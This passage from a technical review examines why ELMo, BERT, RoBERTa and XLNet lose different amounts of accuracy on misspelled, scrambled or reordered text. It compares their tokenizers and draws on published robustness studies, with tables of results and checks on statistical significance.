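In Moradi and Samwald's tests, ELMo lost the fewest points to typos on every task. It is also the only one of the four models that builds each word's vector from its characters. The other three look up a stored vector for every token. Most misspelled words have no stored vector of their own, so the tokenizer splits them into fragments that do. This splitting may explain why BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet lost more points, but that explanation rests on several assumptions, some better supported than others.

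### One misspelled word in four tokenizers

If someone types "doctro" instead of "doctor", ELMo keeps the word whole and runs filters over its letters. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) reuses this part of ELMo and lists its settings. Each character gets a vector of 16 numbers. There are 2,048 filters, ranging in width from one to seven characters, of which 1,024 span seven characters and 512 span six.

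ELMo keeps only each filter's strongest response, so the 32 filters of width one give the same output for "doctro" as for "doctor", which contains the same letters. A wider filter also gives the same output if its strongest response came from an undamaged stretch, such as "doct", and the damaged stretch produces nothing stronger. But three quarters of the filters span six or seven characters, about the length of the word, so many of them will respond differently. ELMo's vector for "doctro" therefore differs from its vector for "doctor", and although both are computed from much of the same information, the design doesn't guarantee that they are close.

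*SCELMo* (2020), which applies ELMo to program code, points out that ELMo still predicts words from a fixed vocabulary, with an "unknown" symbol for everything else. A rare misspelling in the pretraining text can therefore help ELMo predict the neighbouring words, but ELMo never learns to predict the misspelling itself.

BERT first splits text at spaces and punctuation, then applies WordPiece to each word. WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, removes it, and repeats the search on what remains. Two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) shows that BERT keeps "nature" as a single token but splits the misspelling "natuee" into nat, ##ue, ##e. BERT also splits "rathee" (for "rather") into rat, ##hee. Multilingual BERT, which uses the same method with a larger vocabulary, splits "doctro" into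 doc, ##tro (*TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026).

RoBERTa uses byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text. To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order. RoBERTa uses the tokenizer from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. Altıntaş and colleagues show that this tokenizer splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro".

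RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer starts from bytes and joins them into larger pieces. The model then processes these pieces, not individual bytes in the way ELMo's filters process characters. An English letter is one byte, so an English typo breaks a word into pieces much as it does in BERT. Because its tokenizer starts from bytes, RoBERTa doesn't need the "unknown" token, which BERT substitutes for a whole word if the word contains a character missing from its vocabulary. This difference matters for emoji and unusual scripts, but hardly ever for English typos, which consist of ordinary letters.

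XLNet uses SentencePiece, a program that treats spaces as characters and so needs no separate step for finding words. XLNet's vocabulary is of the "unigram" type, in which every piece $s_j$ has a probability. Among all the ways $S(x)$ of splitting a text $x$, the tokenizer chooses the most probable:

$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s\in S(x)}\ \sum_j \log p(s_j).$$

Unlike WordPiece, this method uses the whole word to choose the first piece. XGLM, a multilingual model with the same type of tokenizer, splits the old spelling "capitall" into "capital" and "l". Most of the other tokenizers tested by Altıntaş and colleagues split it into "capit" and "all".

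### Upper and lower case

Capitalization errors don't affect an uncased BERT, because the model lower-cases all text first. This also means it can't use capitals to tell Apple the company from the fruit, which matters for finding names.

A cased model treats "octopus" and "OCTOPUS" as unrelated strings. Its vocabulary may contain only the lowercase form, in which case capitals break up the word as a typo would. Even common words take up several entries. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma-2, for example, has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello". Building words from characters, as ELMo does, helps little because each capital letter has its own vector. Writing a word in capitals therefore changes every letter, whereas most typos change one or two.

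Differences in casing also make the studies harder to combine. Moradi and Samwald tested a cased BERT, while *Noisy Text Data*, *CharacterBERT* and Tao and colleagues used uncased ones. The uncased models received only lower-case input, so their results on typos don't show how stray capitals affect a model.

### How many tokens a typo changes

The argument for blaming the tokenizer has four steps:

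1. A typo changes the sequence of tokens.
2. The new tokens have meanings unrelated to the original word.
3. The later layers of the network cannot fully repair this.
4. A model that builds words from characters should therefore lose less.

Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, put one typo into each of 6,975 search queries and repeated this ten times with new random typos. The queries averaged seven WordPiece tokens. The typo changed two or three tokens in 77% of cases, and the rest were split about equally between one token and four or more. "Information" is one token, but "infromation" becomes "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". Every typo changed at least one token. Even a typo that produces another English word, such as "apply" for "apple", changes a token.

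Tao and colleagues measure the change with a token-edit distance. It counts the fewest tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, and divides by the length of the clean sequence:

$$d(x,\tilde{x})=\frac{\mathrm{Lev}\big(T(x),T(\tilde{x})\big)}{|T(x)|}.$$

Here $T$ is the tokenizer, $x$ the clean text, $\tilde{x}$ the noisy text, and $\mathrm{Lev}$ the number of edits (the Levenshtein distance). In a film review from *Noisy Text Data*, the phrase "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature" has 13 WordPiece tokens. Typos in "its", "and", "rather" and "nature" replace four of these tokens with eight new ones, which gives a distance of 8/13, or 0.62. Deleting the same four words would give 4/13, or 0.31.

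Tao and colleagues replaced 10% of the characters at random in a large set of texts and found an average distance of 0.72 under WordPiece. Dropping 10% of the words gave only 0.09. The corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.11 for GPT-2's tokenizer, which RoBERTa also uses, and 0.86 and 0.09 for the SentencePiece tokenizer of T5, a Google model whose tokenizer is the same type as XLNet's.

The eightfold gap under WordPiece exaggerates how much worse a typo is than a missing word, because character noise hits more words. Replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words ($1-0.9^5$), while dropping 10% of words affects only 10%. For single errors, Tao and colleagues report that one changed character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one dropped word alters 1.0 to 1.7, depending on the tokenizer, so a typo disturbs perhaps two or three times as many tokens as a missing word.

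### Unfamiliar pieces and partial repair

*Noisy Text Data* argues that no combination of the vectors for nat, ##ue and ##e could approximate "nature", since "nat" is a word with a different meaning. This is plausible for the paper's examples, but other typos leave most of a word intact. For instance, multilingual BERT splits "capitall" into capital and ##l. A common typo can even have its own token. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web pages is more likely to have an entry for "teh" than one built from edited text.

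Splitting a word into pieces with unrelated meanings isn't always harmful. BERT's vocabulary splits "paracetamol" into para, ce, tam and ol, none of which relates to painkillers. El Boukkouri and colleagues trained a BERT with this vocabulary on general text and then on medical text. The medical training raised its median score for finding medical concepts in hospital notes from 85.9 to 89.0. A matching model that builds words from characters reached 89.2 after the same two stages. BERT apparently learned what these sequences of pieces meant once they had appeared often enough in its training text.

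A model has little chance to learn any particular typo, because a six-letter word has more than 300 possible misspellings with a single inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letter, and most of them are very rare in any training text. Typos probably cause trouble more because the sequence of word pieces is unfamiliar than because each piece means something else. If so, a model trained on more or messier text could handle typos better with the same kind of tokenizer.

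Zhuang and Zuccon found that search results got worse as the number of changed tokens rose, which suggests that the later layers don't fully repair the damage from a typo. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a typo probably changes the most tokens in long, unusual words, which also tend to matter most in a search query. Losing those words would hurt the results even if the number of changed tokens had no effect of its own.

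The network seems to repair some of the damage from a misspelling, or at least to tolerate it. Tao and colleagues found that, at equal token-edit distance, a word edit moved the text's vector about three times as far as a character edit. A misspelled word leaves fragments in the right position, from which the network can perhaps recover part of the meaning, while a deleted word leaves only its context. Tao and colleagues conclude that token-edit distance strongly influences the damage but does not determine it.

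In the same data, T5's tokenizer had the largest token-edit distance under character noise of the five measured, yet the encoder built on T5 was the most robust of nine encoders to that noise. Its decay rate was 5.7, against 7.2 to 8.7 for the five encoders built on BERT. All nine had gone through contrastive training, so the presence or absence of that training does not explain the exception. Token-edit distance alone therefore cannot predict a model's robustness rank, and the high figure for SentencePiece is no reason to expect XLNet to do worst on typos.

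The tokenizer seems to affect how much models differ. Tao and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' retention as a percentage of its mean. Under character noise, it was 14.2% across all nine encoders, but 8.6% among those with BERT's WordPiece tokenizer and 5.6% among those with the tokenizer of MiniLM, a family of small encoders. When words were missing, it was only 2.2% across all nine. But encoders in this set that share a tokenizer also tend to share an architecture, and some come from the same developers, which could account for part of their similarity.

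### Replacing the tokenizer

The best way to test the argument is to change only how a model receives words. *Noisy Text Data* tried a quick version of this. It took a BERT that Google had already pretrained with WordPiece and, for fine-tuning and testing, replaced the tokenizer with one that fed in whole words or one that fed in runs of up to six characters. The scores below are correlations with human ratings on the STS benchmark, with noise in both the training and the test texts.

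| Tokenizer | Clean text | 5% of characters changed | 10% changed | 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Whole words | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Character runs | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

WordPiece scores highest at every level, but this doesn't show that it is the better tokenizer for noisy text. BERT has stored vectors only for the entries in its WordPiece vocabulary. Most of the character runs, and every whole word missing from that vocabulary, became the same "unknown" token, so the network lost information even from clean text. That is why both replacements start 16 to 20 points behind. The experiment mostly measures the effect of a mismatch between tokenizer and network. A fair comparison would require pretraining BERT again with each tokenizer.

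Tao and colleagues came closer by using a model pretrained on characters from the start. *CANINE* (2021) describes an encoder that takes in single characters, shortens the sequence with convolutions, and passes the result to a deep transformer. Like BERT, it was pretrained on masked-word and next-sentence prediction. Because each character is its own unit, replacing a letter changes only that unit. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE the same contrastive training as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its sentence-similarity score on clean text, while the other three kept 49% to 55%.

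When words were missing instead, all four kept between 85% and 90%. CANINE's advantage appeared only with damaged spelling, which makes a tokenizer effect much more convincing, because a model that was better in general or had seen more text should do better on both kinds of noise. But CANINE also differs from BERT in its layers for shortening the text and in its pretraining data, and the shared recipe covered only the last stage of training. Its use of characters may therefore not account for all of its 15 to 21 point lead.

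### ELMo's character module inside BERT

*CharacterBERT* comes closest to isolating the cause, because El Boukkouri and colleagues replaced BERT's WordPiece vectors with ELMo's character module, which builds one vector per word. They kept the 12 transformer layers the same and increased the module's output from 512 numbers to 768 to fit them. They trained this model and an ordinary BERT on the same Wikipedia and web text for the same number of steps, then on the same medical text. The models were about the same size, with 104.6 million parameters for CharacterBERT and 109.5 million for BERT.

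The CharacterBERT paper tests noise on MedNLI, which works like MNLI but with clinical sentences. Each word had a fixed probability of being misspelled by adding, removing or replacing a character, or by swapping two. CharacterBERT was less than one point ahead of BERT on clean text and about five points ahead with 40% of the test words misspelled. MedNLI has 1,422 test items, so the 95% margin for a gap between two accuracies is at most 3.7 points, even if the two models' answers are treated as independent. The lead on noisy text is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were in the test set.

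Both models became more robust when the training text also contained typos, so BERT can evidently learn to handle misspelled words to some degree. CharacterBERT's character module still gave it an advantage after this training.

The two models also differ in pretraining. BERT learns to predict missing word pieces, while CharacterBERT predicts whole words from a list of the 100,000 most frequent. Predicting whole words is harder and can improve BERT even with its usual tokenizer, so it may account for some of CharacterBERT's gain. CharacterBERT may also have processed slightly more text, since a sequence of 128 whole words contains more text than one of 128 pieces. Neither difference has an obvious connection to typos, and neither gave CharacterBERT much of a lead on clean text.

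This is good evidence that ELMo's character module makes a model more robust to typos, and the module probably explains part of ELMo's small drops. It's unclear how much, because the experiment used one medical task and much heavier noise than the single typos in Moradi and Samwald's tests, and ELMo's low scores on clean text could also explain the small drops. CharacterBERT is a transformer with BERT's two-sided training, so the result doesn't support the idea that LSTMs handle typos better.

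In Zhuang and Zuccon's search experiments, replacing BERT with CharacterBERT improved results on misspelled queries without harming those on clean ones, but results were still considerably worse for misspelled queries than for clean ones. This suggests that the tokenizer, which they call the "root cause" of BERT's weakness, is not the only cause. CharacterBERT's filters still give a misspelled word a different vector from the correct one, and the search model has not been trained on the difference, which would explain the remaining gap.

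### Recent models that differ only in their tokenizer

*TokSuite* has the cleanest design, although its models are not encoders like BERT. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, varying only the tokenizer and keeping the same architecture, starting values and mixture of training text. Three of the tokenizers resemble those of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and a fourth, from Google's ByT5, splits text into single bytes. The table gives the relative drop (the share of the clean score that a model loses) for three kinds of English spelling noise.

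| Tokenizer | Closest match among the four models | Neighbouring-key errors | Deleted letters | Other typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT (WordPiece) | BERT | 24% | 14% | 11% |
| GPT-2 (byte-pair encoding) | RoBERTa | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| XGLM (SentencePiece unigram) | XLNet | 18% | 13% | 11% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | ELMo, loosely | 19% | 9% | 17% |
| Average of all 14 | | 18% | 13% | 15% |

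Reading text as single bytes gives ByT5 no clear advantage here. It does better than average on deleted letters and slightly worse on the other two kinds of misspelling. The gaps are also too small to rank the tokenizers. The English part of the benchmark starts from 40 questions, so if each has one misspelled version of each kind, six percentage points is about two questions.

ByT5 did better on a broader category of English spelling and grammar mistakes, where it lost 4% against an average of 11%, and on neighbouring-key errors in Turkish, where it lost 13% against 24%. Turkish builds long words from many suffixes, and one wrong letter can change how a tokenizer splits the whole word. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but these came to only 100GB of text for ByT5, compared with 264GB for GPT-2's tokenizer and 477GB for XGLM's. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the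 models on equal amounts of text and found similar patterns of robustness.

These results don't contradict *CharacterBERT*, because ByT5 and ELMo's module process characters differently. ByT5's transformer receives a long sequence of bytes and has to group them into words itself. ELMo's module combines each word's characters into one vector before the later layers process it. A typo that adds a letter therefore shifts every later position in ByT5's input, but in ELMo it doesn't shift anything outside the word.

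TokenMonster was the most robust tokenizer in the suite, although it is not byte-based and has only 32,000 entries, learned from English text alone. Its model lost 10% on English noise, against an average of 15%. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it gives a word nearly the same tokens regardless of capitals or a preceding space, whereas most tokenizers store these variants as separate entries. Its model also scored lower on clean text, which complicates the comparison, as ELMo's low clean scores do.

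The table gives no reason to expect any one of the BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet tokenizers to do best on English typos. WordPiece does worst on neighbouring-key typos but ties for best on other typos. The byte-level vocabulary seems unlikely to explain any advantage RoBERTa has over BERT on misspelled English, since both tokenizers break the misspelled words into pieces, and Tao and colleagues found almost the same token-edit distance for both.

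## Spelling noise at rising rates: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet compared

RoBERTa has a reputation for handling typos well, although its tokenizer gives it no clear advantage over BERT on misspelled English. *Noisy Text Data* (Bagla and colleagues, 2021), which extended an earlier paper of the same name from BERT to other models, found that RoBERTa usually scored highest on noisy text but left the reason open. RoBERTa also did best on a medical diagnosis task in *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification* (2024) after the researchers added typos to the test set. Moradi and Samwald's results seem to conflict with these findings, since changing one character per text lowered RoBERTa's score by slightly more points than BERT's on all five of their tasks. But their noise was light, and the ranking could change when more words contain errors or when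 the models have trained on errors.

### One typo in a sentence, or one in every word

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, fine-tuned the large versions of all three models on clean text and tested them on lightly and heavily noised text. The light test used MNLI's sentence pairs with one typo in the second sentence, either two swapped letters or a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.3% for RoBERTa, from 89.2% to 83.5% for XLNet, and from 86.0% to 79.5% for BERT. RoBERTa scored highest on the noisy text and lost the least, both in percentage points and as a share of its clean score (5.2%, compared with 6.4% for XLNet and 7.6% for BERT).

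The LSTM baselines tested by Aspillaga and colleagues cast doubt on their suggestion that self-attention helps the transformers recover the meaning of a damaged sentence. An ordinary bidirectional LSTM fell from 70.2% to 65.0%, losing fewer points than BERT and about the same share of its clean score. A more elaborate LSTM lost 23 points. Because the two LSTMs differ so much, the test doesn't show that either transformers or LSTMs handle typos better.

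For the heavy test, Aspillaga and colleagues damaged every word they could in the passages of the SQuAD question-answering dataset and left the questions clean. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model marked exactly the right words.

| Noise in the passage | "expression" becomes | RoBERTa | XLNet | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | expression | 85.8 | 85.2 | 82.5 |
| Real misspellings | (varies) | 54.9 | 57.4 | 47.7 |
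| Two neighbouring letters swapped | exrpession | 46.1 | 43.0 | 33.8 |
| All letters scrambled except the first and last | esroxiespn | 32.2 | 31.9 | 28.6 |
| One letter replaced by a neighbouring key | exprwssion | 30.4 | 27.2 | 23.1 |
| All letters scrambled | rsnixpoees | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

With swapped letters, BERT goes from 3.3 points behind RoBERTa to 12.3 points behind. XLNet stays close to RoBERTa throughout and beats it on real misspellings. The test has roughly 10,000 questions, so a gap between two scores near 50% must exceed about 1.4 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because several questions share each passage and therefore the same typos. XLNet's 2.5-point lead on real misspellings is probably genuine, but the 0.3-point gap with scrambled interiors is well within the margin of error.

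A wrong key does more harm than a swap, although it changes only one letter and a swap changes two. Aspillaga and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the tokens of a swapped word may have vectors closer to those of the original word, or that swaps are more common in the pretraining text. Swaps may also do less harm because they keep all the word's letters, while a wrong key replaces one. In *Adv-BERT*, too, wrong keys harmed BERT the most of the typos tested, and inserted letters harmed it the least.

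Real misspellings do less damage partly because they affect fewer words. Aspillaga and colleagues took them from records of people's corrections and left a word unchanged if it had no recorded error. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison. Three people retyped 1,190 SQuAD questions without seeing what they were typing, which introduced errors into about 9% of the words. A program that simulated hitting neighbouring keys introduced errors into about 25%. Across four question-answering models, the human typos lowered F1 by an average of 2.4 points and the program's typos by 11.1.

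The program damaged almost three times as many words as human typos did and caused more than four times the harm, so human typos also did less harm per word. Some were slips like "WHat", which many readers would hardly notice. Aspillaga and colleagues think their models' pretraining text already contained common misspellings, but that claim needs evidence about that text.

### What scrambling leaves intact

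When every letter is out of place, BERT scores highest and the three models rank in the reverse of their order on clean text. The gaps are wider than sampling error would suggest, but they are weak evidence of which model copes better with noise, because all three fail on about 19 questions in 20 and an older LSTM model that scored only 60.8% on clean text beats RoBERTa here with 4.1%.

The models do much better when scrambling leaves each word's first and last letters in place. One reason is that this kind of scrambling can't change words of three letters or fewer. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that such words make up about 44% of the running text in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English. If SQuAD's passages are similar, nearly half their words stay unchanged. This would also explain why replacing a single letter in every word lowers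 performance slightly more than scrambling all the interior letters of longer words.

To find out how much information scrambling destroys, Sperduti and Moreo sorted the letters of each word alphabetically, so that all scramblings of a word take the same form. With the first and last letters fixed, "embedding" becomes "ebddeimng". Two words become indistinguishable only if they contain the same letters, like "form" and "from". Just 0.12% of the corpus's 1.09 million distinct words share a form with another word, rising to 1.27% when the first and last letters are sorted too.

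Context is usually enough to identify the right word in the remaining cases. Sperduti and Moreo removed such words from otherwise clean sentences and had BERT choose between the candidates. BERT scored the right one higher about 97% of the time. Many of these choices are easy, such as "with" over the rare word "whit", so always picking the more common word might do nearly as well. The clean context also makes the task easier than reading a passage in which every word is scrambled.

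They then trained three small BERTs from scratch on Wikipedia, one on ordinary text and two on text with sorted letters, and tested them on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. After 500,000 steps, the average scores were 0.712 for ordinary text, 0.675 with interior letters sorted, and 0.694 with all letters sorted. Four times as much training raised the interior-sorted model to 0.709, though the ordinary model didn't get the same extra training. On most of the tasks, a BERT can do almost as well without the order of the letters. The clearest exception was judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the scores after 500,000 steps were 0.195 for ordinary text, 0.106 with interior letters sorted, and 0.072 with all letters sorted.

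This doesn't mean an ordinary BERT can read scrambled text. Sorting gives each word one new spelling, which recurs often enough for the model to learn it like any other word. Random scrambling at test time can turn "expression" into any of about 20,000 strings, even with its first and last letters fixed, and probably none of them appeared in the model's training data. Scrambling preserves most of the information needed to identify the words, so the SQuAD scores collapse mainly because the tokens are unfamiliar.

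GPT-4, a later model, could use that information. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters of every word in short news passages and asked GPT-4 questions about them. Compared with passages whose letters had been replaced with random ones, the scrambled passages gave GPT-4 87.8% of the benefit that the clean passages did. Cao and colleagues could not tell whether this ability came from the model's size, its training methods or errors in its training text.

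### Raising the rate, with typos in the training data

Aspillaga and colleagues count damaged words, while Bagla and colleagues set the percentage of characters to replace with neighbouring keys. To compare the two, suppose that each character has a probability $p$ of being replaced. A word of $n$ letters then contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When 5% of characters are wrong, a five-letter word has about a 23% chance of containing an error, and a ten-letter word has a 40% chance. At 25%, the chance for a five-letter word rises to about 76%, and 37% of five-letter words have two or more wrong letters. The people who retyped questions for Ravichander and colleagues got about 1.8% of characters wrong, so even the lowest rate in Bagla and colleagues' tests, 5%, is nearly three times as high.

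Bagla and colleagues added noise to each dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Each noise level therefore has its own model, fine-tuned on text as noisy as its test text. The scores show how well a model can adapt to noise when it has labelled noisy examples, but not how well it would handle typos absent from its fine-tuning data, which Aspillaga and colleagues measured. Each table cell gives the scores on clean text, at 5% noise and at 25% noise.

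| Task and measure | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, F1 | 0.938, 0.914, 0.758 | 0.947, 0.929, 0.805 | 0.948, 0.922, 0.775 |
| SST-2 sentiment, F1 | 0.918, 0.880, 0.746 | 0.933, 0.893, 0.733 | 0.913, 0.885, 0.721 |
| STS-B similarity, correlation | 0.896, 0.779, 0.355 | 0.906, 0.848, 0.497 | 0.883, 0.746, 0.288 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 0.718, 0.650, 0.330 | 0.824, 0.770, 0.482 | Not tested |
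| CoNLL-2003 names, F1 | 0.945, 0.900, 0.753 | 0.961, 0.936, 0.836 | 0.959, 0.922, 0.819 |

RoBERTa has the highest score of the three models in 23 of 25 noisy conditions, including those at intermediate noise rates. Its lead over BERT grows most on sentence similarity, from 0.010 on clean text to 0.142 at 25% noise, far more than sampling error could produce with 1,500 sentence pairs.

The two exceptions are SST-2 at 20% and 25% noise, where BERT moves ahead. SST-2 has only 872 test sentences, so BERT's lead of 0.013 at 25% noise amounts to about 11 sentences, which is well within the margin of error. RoBERTa's leads of 0.013 to 0.023 at lower noise rates are no more convincing, so the SST-2 results don't show which model is better at any of these noise levels.

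The scores also fall much faster on some tasks than on others. At 25% noise, BERT keeps about 81% of its clean score on both sentiment datasets but only 40% on sentence similarity. Part of this gap arises because guessing earns about 0.5 on two-class sentiment and zero on similarity. BERT keeps 59% of its above-guessing score on both sentiment datasets. The rest of the gap may arise because a review usually contains several clues to the writer's opinion, while a single unreadable word can hide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Sperduti and Moreo's earlier survey describes a similar result for topic classifiers, which lost less accuracy than expected with errors in up to 40% of the words.

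Small differences between the models deserve little weight, because similar tests of the same model have given very different scores. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta's original *Noisy Text Data* tested the small uncased BERT with the same kind of keyboard noise, also in both training and test data. At a 20% noise rate, BERT scored 0.44 on IMDB and 0.54 on SST-2. Bagla and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, used the same version of BERT and got 0.81 and 0.79. The two groups' scores on clean text were nearly equal, so they must have applied the noise or trained the models differently.

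On IMDB, that unexplained gap is 37 points, whereas the widest gap between BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet at any noise level is 4.7 points. Comparing a BERT score from one paper with a RoBERTa score from another therefore can't show which model handles typos better.

### Which word has the typo

A noise rate applies equally to all words, although some matter much more to the answer. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues) ranks words by the gradient of BERT's loss, which measures how strongly a small change to a word's vector would affect the model's error, and treats words with a large gradient as the informative ones. It then tries several typos in a chosen word and keeps the most harmful. The table gives the resulting accuracy on two-class SST, where BERT scored 92.9% without typos.

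| Typos per sentence | Most informative words | Random words | Least informative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

One typo in the most informative word lowers the score by 23.9 points (another table in the paper puts the score at 70.3, which would make the drop 22.6). One typo in the least informative word lowers it by 1.2 points, and even ten typos in uninformative words do less harm than one in the most informative word.

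In the middle column, the program chose words at random but still searched for harmful typos, so the results don't measure the effect of ordinary typing errors. That search is how accuracy could fall to 39.3%, well below the 50% or so that guessing would achieve. Accuracy is lower than in the column for informative words because the attack on informative words keeps returning to words it has already damaged.

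The search makes an even bigger difference on SQuAD. A single typo chosen by the search cut BERT's exact-match score from 80.4 to 23.6 when it was in the question's most informative word, and to 41.8 when it was in the least informative. Ravichander and colleagues added keyboard typos to about a quarter of the question's words without a search, and their BERT's score fell only from 72.8 to 61.8. They also confirmed that the choice of word matters even without a search. Damaging all the function words, such as pronouns and articles, lowered BERT's F1 by 6.7 points, while damaging all the nouns and adjectives lowered it by 11.7.

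Typos in informative words harm BERT most, but people notice them less often than other typos. Sun and colleagues gave ten readers three seconds per sentence to spot errors. When a sentence had five typos in informative words, readers noticed something wrong in about 19 of 100 sentences, compared with 41 when the typos were in uninformative words. An error in a common word like "it" is easy to notice but rarely changes BERT's answer. A text that looks clean at a glance may therefore still contain the typos that affect BERT most.

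### How stable the rankings are

RoBERTa beats BERT on misspelled text in almost every comparison, but its lead on clean text accounts for some of that. It has no such lead on Ravichander and colleagues' questions, where BERT's clean F1 score is 84.7 and RoBERTa's is 84.4. Program-generated typos lowered their scores to 73.6 and 77.0, and human typos to 81.8 and 83.4. RoBERTa lost less in both cases, although with 1,190 questions the gap on human typos could be chance.

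The next table gives RoBERTa's lead over BERT in points. A lead that grows with noise means that RoBERTa has the smaller drop.

| Test | Typos in training? | Lead on clean text | Lead on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, one typo (Aspillaga and colleagues) | No | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| SQuAD passages, swaps in every word (Aspillaga and colleagues) | No | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| SQuAD questions, program's typos (Ravichander and colleagues) | No | −0.2 | 3.3 |
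| SQuAD questions, human typos (Ravichander and colleagues) | No | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| STS-B, 25% of characters (Bagla and colleagues) | Yes | 1.0 | 14.2 |
| CoNLL-2003, 25% of characters (Bagla and colleagues) | Yes | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| SST-2, 25% of characters (Bagla and colleagues) | Yes | 1.5 | −1.3 |
| Average of five tasks, one character change (Moradi and Samwald) | No | 2.0 | 1.1 |

RoBERTa consistently scores higher on noisy text, across tasks and with or without typos in the training data. It is less certain that its score also drops less. Its lead grows in most of these tests but roughly halves in Moradi and Samwald's, for reasons that are unclear. Light noise can't fully explain the halving, because the lead also grew with one typo on MNLI. The lack of noisy training data can't fully explain it either, because Aspillaga and colleagues and Ravichander and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned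 on clean text.

The version of BERT may be part of the answer. Moradi and Samwald used the large cased BERT, while Bagla and colleagues used the small uncased one. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for robustness tests, put typos into the names in CoNLL-2003 and tested the small BERT in both its cased and uncased versions. The cased model fell from 92.2 to 85.0 and the uncased one from 91.3 to 81.3. The uncased model therefore lost almost three points more, which is a larger gap than any between the drops of BERT and RoBERTa in Moradi and Samwald's averages. Some of RoBERTa's lead in Bagla and colleagues' name-finding results could therefore come from comparing it with the weaker BERT.

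ELMo's small drops in Moradi and Samwald's data might only reflect its low clean scores. But in *TextFlint*, a name-finding system with ELMo started slightly above the cased BERT, at 92.5, and still fell less, to 86.2, which supports the view that ELMo copes better with typos in names. It showed no such advantage in question answering, where Ravichander and colleagues added ELMo's vectors to an older system. That system lost 11.6 points to the program's typos, about as many as BERT and four more than RoBERTa. The system had other inputs too, so the loss may not be due to ELMo, but building words from characters evidently didn't protect the system as a whole.

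XLNet's ranking depends on the task. With noise in SQuAD passages, it performed much closer to RoBERTa than to BERT, except under full scrambling. In Bagla and colleagues' tests, it beat BERT at every noise level on film reviews and names, but trailed it at every level on sentence similarity, including on clean text. Which of the two did better on SST-2 varied with the noise level. XLNet's weaker results on similarity, where typos do the most damage, suggest that training on permuted orders did not make it generally better at handling typos.

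## Word order and XLNet's permutation objective

XLNet has no consistent advantage over RoBERTa on typos, but it handles words in the wrong order much better. Moradi and Samwald tested this by rearranging a few randomly chosen neighbouring words in each text, so that "What is the most common eye color?" became "What is the common most color eye?" On the TREC questions, XLNet scored 83.1 after this change, RoBERTa 78.5, BERT 74.5 and ELMo 62.9. The table gives the clean and noisy scores for all five tasks, with the drop in brackets.

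| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 90.4 → 74.5 (15.9) | 93.1 → 78.5 (14.6) | 92.0 → 83.1 (8.9) | 84.8 → 62.9 (21.9) |
| SST | 92.2 → 76.4 (15.8) | 94.0 → 77.5 (16.5) | 93.1 → 83.8 (9.3) | 87.6 → 65.9 (21.7) |
| CoNLL-2003 | 92.6 → 70.7 (21.9) | 93.3 → 71.1 (22.2) | 92.7 → 74.8 (17.9) | 90.2 → 68.5 (21.7) |
| STS | 82.5 → 72.0 (10.5) | 83.9 → 73.9 (10.0) | 83.3 → 75.3 (8.0) | 80.7 → 72.6 (8.1) |
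| WikiQA | 91.6 → 76.7 (14.9) | 94.9 → 79.0 (15.9) | 93.4 → 85.8 (7.6) | 85.5 → 67.3 (18.2) |

XLNet has the highest score on noisy text and the smallest drop on all five tasks, although RoBERTa scores higher on clean text in each. On SST's 2,210 reviews, XLNet beats RoBERTa by 6.3 points, which is too large a lead to be chance given a 95% margin of about 2.3 points. On STS, XLNet's drop is only 0.1 points smaller than ELMo's.

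The lead is also specific to word order. Across the other six kinds of word noise and all five tasks, XLNet's scores range from 1.6 points below RoBERTa's to 0.7 above. If XLNet were better overall, or better with damaged text in general, it should also lead when words are missing or repeated. Something about XLNet, or about how Moradi and Samwald trained it, seems to help it handle changes in word order in particular.

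### What permutation training teaches

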